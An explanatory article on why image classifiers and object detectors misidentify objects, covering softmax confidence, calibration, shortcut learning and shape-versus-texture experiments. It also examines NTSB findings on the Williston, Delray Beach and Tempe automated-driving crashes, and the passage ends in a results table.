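# Why vision models misidentify objects, and how the cause is traced

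## How does a vision model decide what an object is?

A vision model is a computer program that takes in images and names what they show. Phones use vision models to sort photographs, hospitals to help read scans, and cars with automated driving functions to find vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Nearly all are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using a large collection of pictures that people have labelled, so nobody has to write a rule for what a truck looks like. The trained model is usually accurate enough that its errors are surprising. For example, it might label the back of a truck as a billboard and give that label a high score.

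Nobody wrote the model's rule, so there is nothing to look up when it makes a mistake. To find out why it labeled the truck a billboard, investigators have to work from the pictures and the outputs or from the numbers inside the network. It helps to know how the network gets from pixels to a word.

### From pixels to a label

A colour image reaches the model as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers (red, green and blue). *Perception Visualization* (Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi, 2022) treats an image classifier as a function that turns this grid into a list of probabilities, one per label. The model computes these probabilities through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, long the standard design and still a common one, a layer is a set of filters. Each filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and produces a high number wherever the patch under it fits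 a certain pattern. Filters in the first layer respond to edges and patches of colour, and later filters use the output of earlier ones to respond to more complicated arrangements. In ResNet-50, the network that Giulivi and colleagues examined, the last convolutional layer represents a photograph as a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. The network uses these internal numbers, called features, to make its decision.

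The rest is short. In the design that Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*, describe, the network pools each filter's grid into one number, and a final layer of weights combines the pooled numbers into a score for each label. A feature with a large positive weight for "billboard" pushes the billboard score up whenever it is active, and a negative weight pulls the score down. Engineers call this raw score a logit. Logits can take any value, so a last step, the softmax, converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) gives the same sequence: features, a linear layer, logits, softmax. For n labels with logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of label k is

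pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z.

Take an invented case. A white box trailer stands across a road, and a classifier with only three labels receives a photograph of it.

| Label | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| trailer | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| billboard | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.67 |
| sky | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.09 |

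The exponentials add up to 30.19. Each label's probability is its exponential divided by that total, and the model outputs the label with the highest probability, "billboard". The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three changes nothing, but a change in the picture that raised the trailer logit alone by more than 1.0 would switch the label to "trailer". The billboard probability can also rise without any new evidence for a billboard. For example, lowering the sky logit from 1.0 to −2.0 raises the billboard probability from 0.67 to 0.73. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, suspect that this effect helps some artificial images that look like nothing to a person reach high scores.

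Training uses the same probabilities to adjust the model's weights. If the trailer photograph were in the training set with its correct label, the procedure would compute a penalty, minus the natural logarithm of the probability of "trailer" (here about 1.4), and change the weights slightly to reduce it. It would then repeat this with other pictures, many thousands of times. The penalty depends only on the probability of the correct label, so it is the same whether the trailer's wheels or the tarmac under them raised that probability.

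### What the 0.67 means

The softmax guarantees only that the scores are positive and add up to 1, so a score of 0.67 for "billboard" does not necessarily mean a 67 per cent chance that the object is a billboard. To check whether it does, somebody has to run the model on many labelled images and count how often it is right among images given scores near 0.67.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured how closely networks' confidence matches their accuracy. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 are correct. They sorted predictions into 15 bands by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving fuller bands more weight. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs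 in 100 classes, this calibration error was 16.5 per cent, with confidence well above accuracy. A five-layer network of 1990s design was less accurate overall but had a calibration error of only 4.9 per cent. They suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that once a large network labels nearly every training image correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by pushing the probabilities closer to 1.

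The remedy they recommend, temperature scaling, changes a model's confidence without changing its decision. It divides every logit by a single constant, fitted on images held back from training, before the softmax. This cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent. Dividing the trailer's logits by 2 lowers the billboard probability from 0.67 to 0.51, but the model still wrongly labels the trailer "billboard".

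Image models are not always overconfident, though. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer models with three older ones and found the newer ones underconfident on familiar data. ConvNeXt, at 86.2 per cent accuracy, had a calibration error of 0.094, against 0.038 for the older and less accurate Vision Transformer. When they degraded the images or used harder ones, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy, and corrections fitted on clean images could make calibration worse. At the two heaviest levels of corruption, every correction they tried left one model, EVA, worse calibrated than no correction at all. A confidence score tuned on ordinary images may therefore be unreliable in the unusual scenes where it is most needed.

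The score still has some use. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) cites two independent studies in which it did reasonably well at flagging both errors and unfamiliar images. But even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.67 only means that the model is right about two thirds of the pictures with that score. It doesn't show whether the trailer is one of them.

### A fixed list of names

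When an object is not on the list of labels, the shares still have to add up to 1, so some label gets the largest share. Bendale and Boult show a photograph of rocks that a network labels "baseball". Giulivi and colleagues found that a network with no label for neon signs labelled one as a television. Their reconstruction of the sign from its features showed a rectangular object rather like a TV screen. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) shows a giraffe labelled as a cow, a sheep, a dog or a horse.

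In the invented trailer example, removing "trailer" from the list while keeping the other two logits the same raises the billboard probability from 0.67 to 0.88, even though the image hasn't changed. Softmax measures how likely each known class is relative to the other known classes, as *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (2021) explains, so the best match can get a high probability even when it is a poor match. The alternative in that paper gives each label an independent output between 0 and 1 (a sigmoid), so all the labels can score low at once.

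Bendale and Boult argue that adding a label called "other" cannot cover every unknown object, because engineers can collect training examples only of the uninteresting things they have thought of. Having the model refuse to answer below a minimum probability helped somewhat in their experiments. But this method rejects uncertain inputs, and only a small fraction of unknown objects produce low probabilities for every label.

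### Detectors, and models that answer in words

An image classifier labels the whole picture. A road scene may contain dozens of things, so vehicles use object detectors, which output boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), a detector typically starts with about a thousand candidate boxes. It discards those below a confidence threshold, and many designs then remove overlapping duplicates. A detector is trained to find objects from its list of categories and ignore everything else, so unlike a plain classifier, it can give no answer at all.

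That outcome is common. Montoya and colleagues took a detector trained on driving images and ran it on everyday photographs, mostly of things outside its label list. On one set, the detector produced no boxes above the threshold for 59 per cent of the images. In their wider tests, unknown objects that resembled a known class were easier to detect but more likely to be given that class's name, while objects unlike anything in the training data mostly went undetected. A detector would probably therefore be more likely to misname a white trailer, which resembles several things people put beside roads, than a mattress in the fast lane, which it would be more likely to miss.

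A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Its vision encoder turns the image into features, and a language model uses them to generate the reply. SmolVLM2-500M, one of the two models studied in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), pairs an encoder called SigLIP with a small language model. The answer isn't limited to a short list of labels, so it could be "a white lorry parked across the road". But if someone asks the model how sure it is, the reply is also generated text, not a softmax share among objects. Most of the models tested in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) stated more confidence than their accuracy justified. Zhao and colleagues, cited in *Edge Reliability Gap*, found stated confidence near 100 per cent for objects that were not in the picture.

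### Misclassification, miss and false detection

A detector misclassifies a trailer if it draws an accurate box around it but labels it "billboard", and misses the trailer if it draws no box there. Reporting a van where there is only a photograph of a van on a billboard is a false detection.

Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, turn these into definitions that a computer can apply. They measure overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box that overlaps an object of a different class by at least 0.5 is a classification error. A box that overlaps no labelled object by more than 0.1 is a background error, their term for a false detection. An object counts as missed if the detector has not found it and no mislabelled or misplaced box accounts for it. (Their scheme has six types in all; the others cover badly placed boxes and duplicates.)

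The borders between these errors are less firm than the definitions suggest. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) points out that standard scoring mixes objects the detector missed with objects it boxed but mislabelled. The type of error can also depend on the threshold. If a detector gives the invented trailer the same probabilities as before, a threshold of 0.6 keeps the billboard box and the error is a misclassification. Raising the threshold to 0.7 makes the software discard the box, so the error becomes a miss even though the pixels and features are identical. For the printed van, the type of error depends on how the test images were labelled. If the labellers also drew boxes round billboards, a van that fills most of the board overlaps a labelled billboard, and the same rules count it as a misclassified billboard.

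### From the camera to the brakes

On a vehicle, the label is an intermediate result. Usually, a detector draws boxes around the objects in each camera frame, and a tracker links the boxes across frames to estimate each object's path and speed. Another stage combines these tracks with distance and closing speed from radar, or with distance from lidar, which uses laser pulses. Planning software then computes whether to brake.

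An early detection error can deprive later stages of the information they need. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) note in *Beyond Known Objects* that most deployed detectors still have a fixed label list and may fail to recognise road debris, fallen cargo or temporary construction materials. The planner then receives no signal to slow down. Manufacturers compensate with redundant sensors and cautious fallbacks such as an emergency stop. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues argue that a car whose detector is unsure should rely more on its other sensors when braking. That is sensible, but it depends on the detector being unsure when it is wrong. If the detector labels a trailer "billboard" with high confidence, the car has no cue to rely more on its other sensors.

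The stages also use different information. A single frame shows outline, colour, texture and position, but not motion. A detector working on one frame can therefore respond to the trailer's rectangular shape, but the tracker or the radar has to establish that the trailer is stationary. Either one must correct for the car's own movement, because even a parked trailer shifts and grows in a moving camera's view. Someone who says after a crash that the car "took the trailer for a stationary sign" has combined two judgements that can fail separately. The detector may label the trailer correctly, and a later stage may still treat it as part of the roadside. Or the label may be wrong and the car may brake anyway, because the lidar returns show something solid forty metres ahead. Some driving systems feed several frames, or data from several sensors, into one network, which makes the stages less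 distinct.

### Cues, features, shortcuts and confounds

Asked what raised the billboard logit to 3.0, people usually name cues, which are visible properties of the image such as the rectangular outline, the blank white surface or the sky behind it. The network computes features, and a feature may not match any cue that people have a word for. Guo, Anderson and colleagues, who worked with photographs of birds, describe a filter that responds to both blue heads and black heads, so distinguishing the two depends on the activity of other filters.

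A vision model can learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing on pictures where position no longer predicted shape, because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape.

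Position was also a confound, a second property that varies together with the one of interest, so that the data cannot separate them. Size was another, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would all have scored well, and no number of further test pictures with the same layout could have shown which one the network was using. The position shortcut also depended on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken it.

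Several visual cues tend to appear together in images of billboards, which makes their effects on a network hard to separate. Billboards are rectangular and flat, and they often stand against the sky. They also do not move, but a single frame cannot show that. The side of a white trailer, photographed from a low camera, has the same outline and flatness, and often has sky behind it. A billboard logit of 3.0 would be expected from a network that relies on any one of these cues, or on some unnamed mixture of them.

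## What have investigations of road incidents found?

A white trailer like the one in the invented example was involved in a real crash on 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida. The truck pulling it turned left across a divided highway in front of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph. The car was running on Autopilot, a group of Tesla functions that keep a car in its lane, hold its speed and follow the vehicle ahead while the driver supervises. Neither the car nor the driver braked. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died.

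*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is the fullest account of the Williston crash. It reports no record that the system identified the truck at all, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The evidence is poor for a popular version of the story, in which the car's camera took the truck for a sign or a billboard. If that version were right, the crash would involve a misclassification, and it would make sense to ask which cue produced the wrong label.

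### Williston: where the sign came from

Tesla itself mentioned a sign, but in connection with the radar. It did not mention one in its first public statement, which the trade magazine Traffic Technology Today printed in full on 1 July 2016. The company wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver "noticed the white side of the tractor trailer against a ...". Autopilot used both radar and a camera, and Tesla did not say which had failed or use the word "camera". On the same day, DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) attributed the failure to the "autopilot camera". That is a sensible reading, because a bright background makes a white object harder to pick out in an image but does not affect radar.

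Tesla gave more detail that July in an exchange with Mobileye, a company whose vision technology Autopilot used. According to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, Tesla said Autopilot would brake for anything that interrupted the "ground plane" in the car's path, as long as the radar returned a consistent signal. Tesla said the car did not brake at Williston because of the combination of the trailer's high white side and a radar signature that "would have looked very similar to an overhead sign". The trailer's height above the road could plausibly affect both sensors. Its lower edge was a little over three feet up, so a camera image would show road continuing beneath it, and the radar echo would come from a raised object, as it does with a sign gantry.

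"Would have looked" sounds like a reconstruction rather than a reading from a recording. By the end of the month Tesla was less definite. On 28 July its staff briefed aides of the US Senate Commerce Committee, and a person familiar with the discussions described them to the Associated Press. Tesla had two main theories, CBS News (2016) reported, and in both the cameras missed the truck. Either the radar missed it too, or the computer treated the radar signal as false, possibly from an overpass or a sign. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Searching for Explanation of Tesla Autopilot Crash* (2016) adds that Tesla had designed the system to "tune out" structures such as bridges to avoid false braking, so the software might have discarded a genuine echo. Tesla would not discuss the meeting, except to say that it had not suggested that the cameras or the radar "caused" the accident.

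Digital Trends' *Tesla is considering two theories to explain Autopilot-related crash* summarised the radar theory as one in which "sensors" detected the truck but mistook it for an overhead object such as a bridge. Readers who know that the car has a camera will naturally count it among the sensors, which may explain the popular version, in which the camera mistook a truck for a sign. In Tesla's own account, the camera missed the truck and the radar software may have misread the echo. Even "misclassification" may be too strong a word for what the radar software did, because it could have filtered out the echo for matching a fixed, raised object without assigning it a label such as "sign".

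### Was the white paint the problem?

The conditions at Williston were compatible with a loss of contrast. The weather was clear, and the sun was high and behind the car, so it would have lit the side of the trailer that faced the camera. *Special Crash Investigations Program* (Herrera, 2018) describes how investigators from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, put similar vehicles at the scene and measured the lines of sight. From the driver's seat, the whole truck came into view at 961 feet, almost nine seconds away at 74 mph. A witness told the NTSB that sun glare was not a problem. This evidence does not establish what contrast the camera recorded, and no picture of the approach survived from which to measure it.

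Paint and sky may not be the whole explanation. NHTSA tested the braking of a Tesla Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. The Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither car responded effectively to a target vehicle that crossed its path or turned left in front of it. The NTSB does not give the colour of the targets or the state of the sky, but the failure of both makers' systems on the same manoeuvres suggests that the manoeuvres mattered more than the colour. None of the companies NHTSA contacted had designed the automatic braking on its models up to 2016 to handle crossing vehicles. Mobileye told Electrek that its systems would begin to detect vehicles turning across the path in 2018.

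So the camera software may have had no category for a truck seen side-on, in which case it could have missed the truck in any weather. This is only an inference, and a missing category may not be the full explanation. The NTSB explains that, with cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object the camera couldn't classify as a vehicle, if both the camera and the radar detected it. Presumably, then, at least one sensor didn't detect the trailer, or the software discarded the detection.

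Morris (2016), in *Fatal Tesla Crash Suggests Autopilot ‘Blind Spot’*, reports another explanation, proposed by the motoring journalist Jason Torchinsky, that the radar in the car's nose might not have covered obstacles at windscreen height. In support, Morris cites a crash in Utah in which an unoccupied Model S, moving at low speed under its "Summon" parking function, drove into the overhanging tail of a trailer. The two crashes caused similar damage, but the Williston car approached from farther away. A radar beam that spreads upward by only three degrees reaches about 16 feet above the sensor at a distance of 300 feet, well up the side of a trailer. A blind spot just above the bonnet would therefore explain the Utah crash better than the one at Williston, where the car approached the trailer for several seconds.

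### What the Williston log held

Tesla gave the NTSB records of 53 variables and text relating to 42 error messages, covering the 42 hours before the crash. The variables Herrera lists include speed, pedal position, braking, steering angle, the state of the cruise control, motor torque, and the presence and distance of a vehicle ahead, but not an object's label.

These numbers gave a detailed picture of the car's behaviour. For example, the demand on the motors began to fall steadily about 9.7 seconds before impact, which showed investigators that the car was going downhill. The log was far less informative about the truck. The cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, so that function had been working, but it detected none in the last 95 seconds. The log would look the same if both sensors had missed the truck, and probably also if the radar had detected it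 but the software had discarded the echo before the cruise control could use it. The log therefore can't be used to choose between Tesla's two theories.

Investigators also recovered images from the car's memory card, but they came from an earlier, unrelated event. No commercial tool could read the car's data, so the NTSB had to rely on Tesla to retrieve and interpret it.

The NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that the system did not identify this one. It named the probable cause of the crash as the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. That finding concerns responsibility for avoiding the collision, and neither confirms nor rules out any explanation of what happened in the camera software.

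### Delray Beach: the same crash without the bright sky

A very similar crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. A Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot was travelling at 69 mph when a truck pulled out of a farm driveway and crossed in front of it at about 11 mph. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint and passed underneath, killing the car's driver. The car gave no collision warning, and neither it nor the driver braked, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

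The Delray Beach crash happened at 6:17 a.m., four minutes before civil twilight began, so the camera can't have lost the trailer's white side against a bright sky. The trailer had amber marker lights along its side and red-and-white reflective tape along its lower edge. If the failures at Williston and Delray Beach had a common cause, it was more likely the crossing truck than the lighting.

This time the car had saved images, and Tesla gave the NTSB about six seconds of video from the forward camera, still images from all eight cameras, a report from the car's event data recorder and other logged data. The forward video shows the truck crossing, and investigators used it to estimate the truck's speed. They judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action.

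Tesla is the only source for how the vision software interpreted those pictures. The company told the NTSB that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat". It also said that no object detected by the vision system ever matched one in the radar data. Automatic braking on this car required such a match. Tesla said it had not designed the warning and braking systems to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed.

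The word "consistently" means that the software could have detected the truck in some frames and lost it in others, or detected it without rating it a threat. Either would be a different fault from never detecting it. Tesla also said that complex or unusual vehicle shapes can delay or prevent classification, but it described this as a general limitation and did not say it had happened here. The incident is best described as a miss by the camera system, perhaps an intermittent one, with no reported label. Because the two sensors never agreed on an object, it is also unclear whether the radar detected the truck and rejected it.

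### Why a crossing truck resembles a fixed sign on radar

The speeds at Delray Beach show why radar is a weak check on a camera in this situation. An automotive radar measures the distance to an object and, from the change in frequency of the echo, how quickly that distance is shrinking. It gets no direct measurement of sideways speed. Suppose a car travels at speed v and a truck moves at speed u towards the car's path, at right angles to it. If θ is the angle between the car's heading and the line from the radar to the reflecting point, the closing speed is

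v cos θ + u sin θ

For a fixed object, u is zero, which leaves v cos θ. At Delray Beach, the car's speed v was 69 mph and the truck's speed u was about 11 mph. If both vehicles held their speeds, the part of the trailer the car would hit would always be 11 feet to the side for every 69 feet ahead, an angle of about 9 degrees.

| Reflecting object | Angle | Closing speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed object straight ahead | 0° | 69.0 |
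| Sign 16 feet above the radar, 300 feet ahead | 3° | 68.9 |
| Part of the crossing trailer that is straight ahead | 0° | 69.0 |
| Part of the crossing trailer that the car will hit | 9° | 69.9 |
| Fixed sign in the same direction | 9° | 68.1 |
| Truck driving ahead in the same lane at 55 mph | 0° | 14.0 |

A truck driving ahead at 55 mph is easy to tell from the scenery because its closing speed is 55 mph lower than that of anything fixed. The crossing truck's closing speed differs by only 1.7 mph from that of a fixed sign in the same direction, and the part of the trailer straight ahead of the car has the same closing speed as a fixed object.

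Radar software can detect sideways movement by comparing an object's position from one moment to the next, but there was little time to do so here. The truck was moving at 11 mph, or about 16 feet per second. Judging by its length and the point of impact, its front would have entered the car's path about 2.6 seconds before the collision, when the car was some 260 feet away. From then on, some part of the long, flat-sided truck was always straight ahead, returning an echo with the same closing speed as a stationary wall.

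At Williston, the truck's closing speed would have matched a fixed sign's less exactly. The truck was coming from the opposite direction, so early in its turn it was still moving partly towards the car and closing faster than a sign would. The difference would have shrunk to almost nothing only as the truck swung across the lanes. Tesla's radar explanation is therefore plausible for the last part of the approach but less so for the start. In either crash, a filter that discarded fixed objects to avoid false braking could also have discarded the truck.

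### Tempe: a sequence of wrong labels

Records of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, show the wrong labels that a vehicle's software gave a pedestrian, with times to a tenth of a second. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's experimental software was driving the vehicle, a Volvo SUV with a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, while an operator supervised. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software classified her from first detection onwards.

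| Seconds before impact | Label (sensor) | Predicted path | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection, with an estimate of speed |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static | Treated as a new object with no history |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static | New label, history unavailable |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the SUV's left | Label kept, so history and an assumed goal apply |
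| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other in turn (lidar) | Static and left lane in turn | Each change removes the history again |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static | New label, history unavailable |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the lane to the SUV's left | Label kept, so it should travel with traffic |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Static, partly in the SUV's lane | SUV plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the SUV's lane, on its path | Too late to steer around; emergency |

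The labels mattered so much because the software used them to predict how objects would move. It combined each object's tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already found it, with a goal based on its label and location. For example, it would normally predict that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. When the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier history and started a new one. An object newly labelled "other" had no goal either, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was.

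She was walking across the road the whole time, but the software mispredicted her path in two ways. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her moving sideways, and went back to predicting that she was "static". When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software assigned her a goal based on that label, which was to travel along the road. It expected a "vehicle" or "bicycle" in the left lane to continue in that lane, on a path that did not cross the SUV's.

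Consistently classifying the woman as a pedestrian might have helped. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, but it could use their measured velocity to predict a crossing if it continually detected them and classified them as pedestrians. It never classified her as one. The NTSB found that the design had not taken jaywalking pedestrians into account. The label "bicycle" was at least partly right, since she was pushing one, but the software's assumption about bicycles was wrong for someone on foot.

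The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second because of concerns about false alarms, leaving the operator to intervene. She had been looking down towards the centre console, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The SUV was still travelling at 39 mph when she took the steering wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

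In Tempe, the system detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact but misclassified her several times. This is the clearest of these cases on labels, but it is weak evidence about vision. The NTSB's table attributes the labels to radar and lidar, and none to a camera. The software combined all three kinds of sensor to classify objects, so the cameras may have contributed, but she becomes visible in the forward video only about two seconds before impact. By then the system had already classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Lidar measures distances to surfaces, so colour, sky and painted texture are unlikely to explain the early labels.

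### A picture of a vehicle, and vehicles lost from the picture

In 2024 the Chinese carmaker Li Auto said that the system in one of its L9 cars had mistaken a vehicle pictured on a billboard for a real one. That explanation is much closer to the popular version of Williston. The error was a false detection, and this is the only case here in which the maker itself said that its system had mistaken one visible thing for another.

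Accounts differ on whether the billboard showed a truck or vans, and on whether it stood beside the road or hung over it. Its position affects how surprising the error is. Radar would not necessarily have revealed the camera's mistake, because a billboard is solid and a fixed board straight ahead approaches at the car's own speed, just as a parked van would. A board beside the road should be distinguishable by its direction, at least on a straight stretch. An overhead board lies in the same direction as the lane, and a radar that measures height poorly could place it in the car's path. The company's explanation also does not identify which part of the picture caused the error. A realistic picture of a vehicle has the outline, wheels, windows and colours of a real one, and any of these could have raised the score.

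NHTSA's 2026 engineering analysis of Tesla's driver-assistance system concerns a different kind of failure, in which reduced visibility degrades the camera image and the system misses objects it would otherwise detect. These misses provide little evidence about which cue a network relies on when the image is clear, and they are not further examples of trucks mistaken for billboards.

### What the records preserve

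The three American investigations had very different evidence. The Williston log recorded what the car did and whether it was following another vehicle. The Delray Beach video also showed what was in front of the camera, so in principle an engineer with the same software could rerun it on the frames and inspect the bounding boxes. At Tempe, Uber supplied a playback of the sensor data, along with the labels and predicted paths, so the NTSB could reconstruct the sequence of errors without inferring it from the car's braking.

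Even the Tempe table doesn't explain why the network produced each label. It shows that lidar data produced "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, but not which property of the data led to that label instead of "other", because a log of outputs doesn't record how the network computed them. The published material also gives no scores for the competing labels, so readers can't tell how close the network came to choosing "pedestrian".

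After Williston, the NTSB concluded that nobody could analyse or verify such vehicle data without the manufacturer's involvement. It also found that the 15 measurements in the federal standard for event recorders were inadequate for establishing even who or what was controlling an automated vehicle. It asked the US Department of Transportation to define new data showing whether the driver or the automation was in control, and how often and for how long each acted. Those data would settle many disputes about responsibility, but a recorder that met only those requirements could still omit what label the software gave a truck, or whether it gave one at all.

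## Which visual cues do image classifiers rely on?

Researchers test which cues a classifier relies on by making pictures in which cues such as outline and background disagree, or by removing one cue and counting how many answers change. Most of these experiments used classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, not the software of a particular car. A crash investigator, who has only what the camera recorded, can use the results to judge which explanations of an error on the road are more likely, but not to establish which one is right.

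### Outline against texture

The best-known of these experiments used images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 such images from 16 categories, including cars and trucks, using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. People and four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) then classified the images. Among answers that match either the shape or the texture, researchers now use the term "shape bias" for the share that match the shape. Shape bias was 95.9 per cent for people, 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, the highest of the four networks. ResNet-50 labelled the cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant", with a score of 64 per cent.

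The networks had also recognised black silhouettes and line drawings much less often than people did, which suggested that they rely on texture. But such pictures look unlike anything in ImageNet, so the networks may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar, not because they lacked texture. Geirhos and colleagues gave more weight to the results from the repainted pictures because those look more like photographs.

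They also showed that small details are often enough to classify ImageNet pictures. BagNet is a variant of ResNet-50 that looks only at small patches and cannot use the way distant patches relate to each other. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, its five best guesses still included the right label for 70 per cent of ImageNet pictures. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. When BagNet was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, its score fell to 10 per cent. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81 per cent, which shows that its design does not force it to prefer texture.

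### What "rectangular" can mean

The claim that an older network classified a trailer as a billboard because both are rectangular may contradict the claim that such networks relied little on shape, depending on what "shape" means.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, took six silhouettes that the network VGG-19 could recognise, including a hammer, a violin and a warplane. They cut each one up and rearranged the parts, which kept most of the edges but destroyed the overall shape. The right label stayed among VGG-19's top five guesses for five of the six, while people who saw the pictures for one second recognised only 23 per cent. The researchers then kept the overall shape but gave the outline a sawtooth edge. People recognised 92 per cent of these pictures, but VGG-19 did not have the right label among its top five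 for any of them, and on average ranked it about 96th.

The experiment was small, with only six objects and one network, but its two results went in opposite directions for people and for VGG-19, so difficult pictures are unlikely to explain the difference. The network used local shape, meaning short stretches of edge, curves and corners, but made little use of global shape, the way those pieces fit together. Baker and colleagues suspect that even an object's proportions may be largely inaccessible to networks of this kind.

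When a network labels a trailer "billboard", the explanation "it was rectangular" could mean that the network registers four sides enclosing a long flat panel, which would be surprising in a network like VGG-19. It could also mean that the network responds to long straight edges and square corners wherever they occur, which fits the evidence well. Trailers and billboards share these edges and corners, so the explanation still holds, but in a weaker form than most people would give it. In principle, someone could test this by cutting a picture of the trailer's side into large pieces and rearranging them. If the network still labeled the picture "billboard", it did not need the rectangle to produce that label.

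The label a classifier chooses is a poor guide to the cue it used. When Baker and colleagues showed VGG-19 outline drawings of 40 animals and objects, "envelope" was its first or second choice for 14 of them. Envelopes are rectangular, but most of the drawings had nothing rectangular in them. The researchers think the network was responding to thin black lines on white, which resemble writing on an envelope.

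In the same work, the researchers also filled silhouettes with the textures of other objects. VGG-19 gave the shape's label a higher probability than the texture's for 14 of 20 manufactured objects, but only 3 of 20 animals. Manufactured things, including vehicles, come in many colours and materials and often have distinctive parts, so a network may learn to rely on their edges more. Colour still had an effect. VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for 20 of 40 black silhouettes, but only 9 when the same silhouettes were red and 7 when they were white. Its top five guesses for a red cannon included "fire engine".

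### Was it texture at all?

Later researchers have questioned whether the test with the elephant-skinned cat measures reliance on texture. In the original experiment, the "texture" of a manufactured object was often a picture of many copies of it, such as rows of bottles, which contain many bottle-shaped edges. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the repainting covered the background as well as the object, so texture filled a larger area than shape. They also note that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

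Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time, instead of making cues compete, and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid, with its smaller pieces, also broke up parts such as a wheel or a face. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

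| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision Transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP Vision Transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

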